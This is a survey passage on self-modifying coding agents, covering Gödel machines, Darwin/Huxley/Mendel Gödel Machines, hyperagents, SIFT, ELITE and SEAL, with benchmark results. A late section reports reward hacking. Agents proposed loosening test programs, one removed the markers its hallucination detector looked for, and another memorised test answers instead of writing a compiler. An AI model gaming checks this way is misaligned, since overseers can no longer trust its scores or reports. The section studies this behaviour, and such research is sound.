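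More recent systems mostly don't require proof that a change is useful. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, practical designs rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores instead, and no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Statistical acceptance rules such as TRUST and REUSE keep part of Schmidhuber's idea, because the agent adopts a change only if it meets a stated standard of evidence.

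These rules usually compare how well two versions perform now, whereas the target theorem compares everything that would follow from each choice. A version that scores slightly worse now but makes much better changes later could satisfy the target theorem and still fail a benchmark test. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, tries to account for this by estimating how well a version's descendants will perform.

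## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived. These agents edit their code, run the edited version on a set of test tasks, and judge the edit by its score instead of proving that it is an improvement.

Language models made it practical for agents to rewrite their own code, mainly by writing better edits. The self-modifying policy of 1997 drew its changes at random, and only about 200 of roughly 500,000 survived. In a run that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* analyses, a language model made seven separate edits to the same coding agent. Six of them raised its score on 60 programming tasks from 60.0 per cent to between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent. The seventh lowered it to 3.3 per cent. If most edits produce a working program, it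 is feasible to test each one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why they gave up on proofs. A tool for running tests might help an agent built on one model but hinder an agent built on another. Proving that it helps would require axioms about how the model responds to it, and so in effect about billions of weights. Testing the agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, requires no such axioms. But a benchmark measures the agent only on a sample of tasks, so it brings back the errors caused by noisy scores and repeated selection.

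Two earlier systems let a language model improve the program that was calling it. STOP (2023) starts with a short "improver" program, which prompts a model to improve other programs, and then runs the improver on its own code. It rates each improver by the quality of the programs it produces. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that STOP found several strategies for improving itself, including genetic algorithms. Gödel Agent (2024) edits itself while it runs. Ren and colleagues note that it does this by monkey patching, or replacing a program's functions in memory without restarting it.

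In both systems, some tasks do not use the skills that self-improvement requires. Getting better at reading comprehension, for example, does not make an agent better at editing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by testing its agents on programming, since editing an agent is a programming task.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with a single agent, which consists of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. Each round then produces one new agent:

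1. A search program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a feature to add. A handwritten procedure guides this step.
3. The parent receives its proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code.
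4. The search program tests the new agent on ten tasks, to find out whether it can still edit code, and then on 50 more. In the main experiment, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two so far gets another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Suppose, for example, that when choosing a parent, the search program weighted each agent by its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks and has three children would get a weight of 10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children would get a weight of 30, making it three times as likely to be chosen.

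The success-story algorithm would undo a change that lowered the agent's reward rate, but the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weaker agent and may return to it later, much as Kirsch and Schmidhuber's method keeps a collection of networks. This turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that people had checked for solvability. A second used Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each and then tried the best agents in other conditions:

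| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

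The successful edits let agents view files by line and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also had agents make several attempts at a task and another model choose the best. The evolved scaffold tripled the performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that had done no better than the old one in the original scaffold.

The agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. If it did equally well on those tasks in the full test, it gained only about 14 points on the other 175. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the other tasks, but the search had partly fitted the agent to the 50 it used.

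Two reduced versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. In one, the starting agent made all the edits, so the improver never changed. Its agents improved in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one poor change made later progress harder.

Of these, the version with a fixed improver comes closest to testing self-reference. It suggests that a better coding agent also makes better edits to coding agents, but it doesn't show that improvement speeds up. The suggested link is easy to believe when the better agent no longer has to rewrite whole files.

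### An improver that can rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes features using a handwritten procedure that suits programming but not much else. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents replace that procedure with the editable meta agent described earlier, which can also read the whole archive and its past results.

The researchers had hyperagents learn, in the same run, to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

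| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the starting meta agent making every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. As in the mathematics-grading test, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a method that never fixed this stayed at zero. The researchers also gave any agent that failed an early check in either field zeros for the remaining tasks in both. The fairest comparison is with the hand-customised version, over which the hyperagents' lead was not statistically significant. Matching a procedure designed by people is still a good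 result for an automatic method.

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent in 80 rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Making the improver editable brought no clear advantage in coding, the field for which people had designed the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed improver.

Some hyperagents added tools for improving themselves. One wrote a program to record every version's scores and compute whether they were rising. Another kept notes between rounds. In one, it wrote that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous round, and planned stricter grounds for rejection. Later edits were reflexive in Koch's sense because they drew on notes like these.

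For the transfer to grading olympiad mathematics, described earlier, the researchers chose meta agents from these runs by how much their descendants improved, giving less credit for improvements many generations later. In a longer test, the benefit of transfer looks more like a head start. After 200 rounds with everything editable, hyperagents that began with the transferred code scored 0.640 on grading, compared with 0.610 for those that began from scratch. This difference was not statistically significant either.

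The researchers also gave a transferred meta agent an existing grading program to improve. On the full set of problems, the program's accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, while the average size of its grading errors barely changed.

### Choosing an ancestor

Later systems mostly keep the scope of the Darwin Gödel Machine and change how the search allocates compute. A Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and according to Fu and colleagues, evaluation in such searches can cost $22,000 or more.

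The Huxley Gödel Machine starts from the observation that a good coder is not always a good ancestor. To choose a parent, it pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agents A and B and their children have each attempted 20 tasks:

| | Agent | First child | Second child | Clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 solved | 8 solved | 7 solved | 27 of 60 |
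| B | 10 solved | 13 solved | 14 solved | 37 of 60 |

A has the higher score of its own, but B has the better clade. The system doesn't always choose the best clade, because some clades have had few tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. For each agent, the search draws a random number

$$\pi \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s),\ \kappa(1+n_f)\big)$$

and edits the agent with the highest draw. Here $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of tasks that the clade has solved and failed, and κ controls how much chance enters. The draws for a clade with many tests stay close to its success rate, while those for a little-tested clade vary widely, so it sometimes wins and gets its chance.

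A similar draw, based on each agent's own results, determines which agent to test next. The search adds a new agent only when the total number of tests, raised to a power α, is at least the number of agents. If α is 0.6, for example, 200 tests are enough for about 24 agents.

The rule can still give wrong results. Fu and colleagues point out that the Huxley Gödel Machine tests agents on different random tasks, so an agent may score well because its tasks were easy.

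### Giving the editor more to read

The Huxley Gödel Machine bases each edit to an agent on the record of one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of edit that draw on more of the records in the archive. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks and looks for a common weakness. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from a different line of descent, and adapts whatever worked without copying the other agent's code. The search also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes these comparisons possible more often.

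Comparisons narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks one of the ten at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that sound comparisons improve the odds in a simplified model of this kind. In their simulations, the advantage disappears when comparisons add no information.

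They then ran both systems with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same starting agents, with 200 tests and 24 new agents per system. The last two rows show how well the agents that evolved on Polyglot performed on benchmarks not used in the search.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
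| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The SWE-bench Verified test had 60 tasks, so a five-point lead amounts to three tasks. The variation between runs may also be large. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lines of descent but kept those between tasks, their system scored 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, below the Huxley Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. They acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance, and the gains on unfamiliar benchmarks also suggest a real improvement.

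Both systems can change the same parts of an agent, and they used equal numbers of tests and edits and similar numbers of tokens per step. They differ in what the editor can read, so this is evidence that wider read access helps when the scope of edits is fixed.

### Judging code by reading it

In SIFT, the method of Fu and colleagues, a language model judges new agents before they take most of their tests. Testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6.00 and took about 2.6 hours of processor time. A judge model can read the complete code of two agents and pick the better one for about 4 cents. The judge compares each new agent that passes a quick check with up to ten strong rivals.

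SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. The search favours parents that the judge ranks high, that do well in the tests, and that it has not used many times. Before an agent is tested, the search can choose it for further editing based on the judge's ranking.

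With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT reached 35.1 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark with a judge and 29.8 per cent without one. Three more runs with a judge ended between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent.

In a test on command-line tasks, reading the code helped identify a better agent than the search scores did. During the search, the highest-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. In three full tests of 89 tasks, however, it solved an average of 25.0, and the starting agent solved 26.0. The agent that the judge ranked first had solved 18 tasks during the search but averaged 32.7 in the full tests. The judge's comments explain part of the difference. The top scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

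Fu and colleagues concede that their best judges were stronger models than the ones doing the coding. Much of the judgment therefore came from outside the agent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also adds a judgment before the full Polyglot test, but this comes from a reviewer agent that evolves with the coding agent.

### A search without test scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes ELITE, a method that uses no task scores during its search. In each round, a model reads the current agent's code, proposes seven focused improvements, and makes each one in a separate copy of that agent. Fixed programs discard versions that don't run or that break required interfaces. The model then reads the surviving versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current one only if it passes a stricter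 set of checks.

In one case, the model combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with another that let it see whether the command had failed. A system whose archive treats each agent as a unit would have had to select one version and rediscover the other change later.

The November 2026 paper compares ELITE with the two older systems, with all three running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search, and the final test on that benchmark reused those tasks. The other two benchmarks were new to all the agents.

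| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The older systems gained over 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE gained slightly less on those tasks but kept part of that gain on the others. In a single run, a variant that chose among the seven versions by their test scores fit this pattern, reaching 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 per cent on Polyglot, below the starting agent's score.

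These results are hard to reconcile with the good transfer that Zhang and colleagues reported for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference may be that their starting agent solved only 14 to 20 per cent of tasks, so almost any sensible tool would have helped on every benchmark. A better starting agent leaves fewer such improvements to find. ELITE also improved an established agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and from 72.0 to 78.0 per cent on Polyglot, though only in one run.

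ELITE still needs an acceptance rule. Without the fixed checks, its average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 per cent, more than ten points below the starting agent. The checks only establish that an agent works, so the model has to judge whether a change is worthwhile, presumably drawing on what it learned about good software in training. In the run the paper analyses, ELITE accepted five new agents in ten rounds, but two of them were worse than their predecessors.

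### Changing the weights

All these systems leave the underlying model unchanged, but SEAL, a system for "self-adapting" language models that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, changes the model's weights. When the model receives a new passage, it writes training examples based on the passage, and an ordinary fine-tuning program trains it on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing examples that make its updated version better at answering questions. The updated models remembered the passages better than models trained on the original text alone, but they tended to forget earlier passages as updates accumulated.

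Niu and colleagues describe methods for updating a model while it is in use. Some change only a small set of added weights or the layers that rescale the network's activations, and others change every weight. They don't count saving data for a later round of training, because the system in use gains nothing from it.

Like any model that writes its own training examples, SEAL counts as self-modifying only if the fine-tuning program is considered part of the system. The scope of its self-modification can't be ranked against that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can change its scaffold but not its weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts to train a new model, but they left this for future work because of the computation required.

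### Did a wider scope help?

The systems differ less in what they can change than their names suggest. In all of them, some fixed part has a say in which changes survive:

| System | Can change | Can read | Fixed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | code of the improver | its code | model, measure of quality | quality of the programs it improves |
| Gödel Agent | its running code, including the part that makes changes | its running code | model | task results |
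| Darwin Gödel Machine | tools, prompts and workflow | its code and test logs | model, proposal procedure, choice of parents | benchmark |
| Hyperagents | the same, plus the meta agent | its code, the archive and past results | model, tests, choice of parents | task scores |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | agent's code | its code and one failed attempt | model, search rule | benchmark results of the clade |
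| Mendel Gödel Machine | agent's code | its code and attempts by itself and others | model, search rule | benchmark results of the clade |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | code of the coding agent and reviewer | its code | benchmark | reviewer and benchmark |
| SIFT | agent's code | its code and test logs | coding model, test program, search rule | another model and benchmark |
| ELITE | agent's code | its code, trial versions and notes on past changes | model, search procedure, checks | the model itself, after fixed checks |
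| SEAL | model's weights | the new text | fine-tuning program, reward | task results after the update |

In ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of hyperagents, an improver that could change outperformed a fixed one. But the fixed one was the starting improver, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple. A programmer who wanted a fixed improver would presumably choose a better one, as the researchers did when they customised the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand.

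The experiments compare the methods after the same number of rounds, but rounds can differ in how much computation they use. For example, a hyperagent can rewrite its control flow to call the model more often. The best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts at each task, so part of their higher score may come from extra computation during the test. An experiment at equal compute would give every method the same number of tokens, both for the search and for the final test.

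The mathematics-grading results are a rough test of whether an improver has to stay editable. Hyperagents reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with the transferred meta agents frozen, and 0.640 after 200 rounds with everything editable. Being editable helped produce good meta agents in the first place, but continuing to edit them seems to have added little on this task. There may not have been much left to gain.

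The experiments therefore provide evidence only that an agent that can revise its improver does better than one with a crude, fixed improver over the same number of rounds. They don't establish that a wider scope helps at equal compute or beats a well-designed fixed improver.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that depends on test scores can raise them by weakening the tests. In SIFT's Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures occasionally proposed changes to the test program, such as longer time limits or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked these changes by restricting which files an agent could write to and rejecting any edit to the test code. No such edit entered the final experiments.

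The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a more direct case in a side experiment that rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they had not run. One agent scored highly by removing the markers that the detection program looked for, so the invented results went undetected. This resembles the tracking agent that sets its own error to zero, except that this agent left the scoring formula unchanged and altered the evidence that went into it.

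An agent can also get a misleadingly high score on a test that it cannot edit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not the tests that combined those features. They did not rewrite themselves, but they repeatedly revised their programs based on the visible scores, much as a self-modifying agent revises its own code.

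Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test but did much worse on the hidden ones. For one agent, Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points across three search strategies. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as a measure of gaming, which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but fail together may contain honest mistakes. For an acceptance rule, though, the cause makes little difference, because the visible score is too high either way. If the search uses other tasks, as with hyperagents, hidden tests expose the problem only after the search.

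The Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines both used SWE-bench Verified to guide their search, and ELITE used it to measure transfer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". In February, OpenAI had published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Some problems had also appeared in leading models' training data. These faults affect a comparison of two scaffolds around the same model less than they affect a single score, but an agent can still raise its score by satisfying a faulty test.

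### The laboratory as the agent

If the system includes a whole laboratory and its staff, the models also help change the system that produces their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made these ratings.
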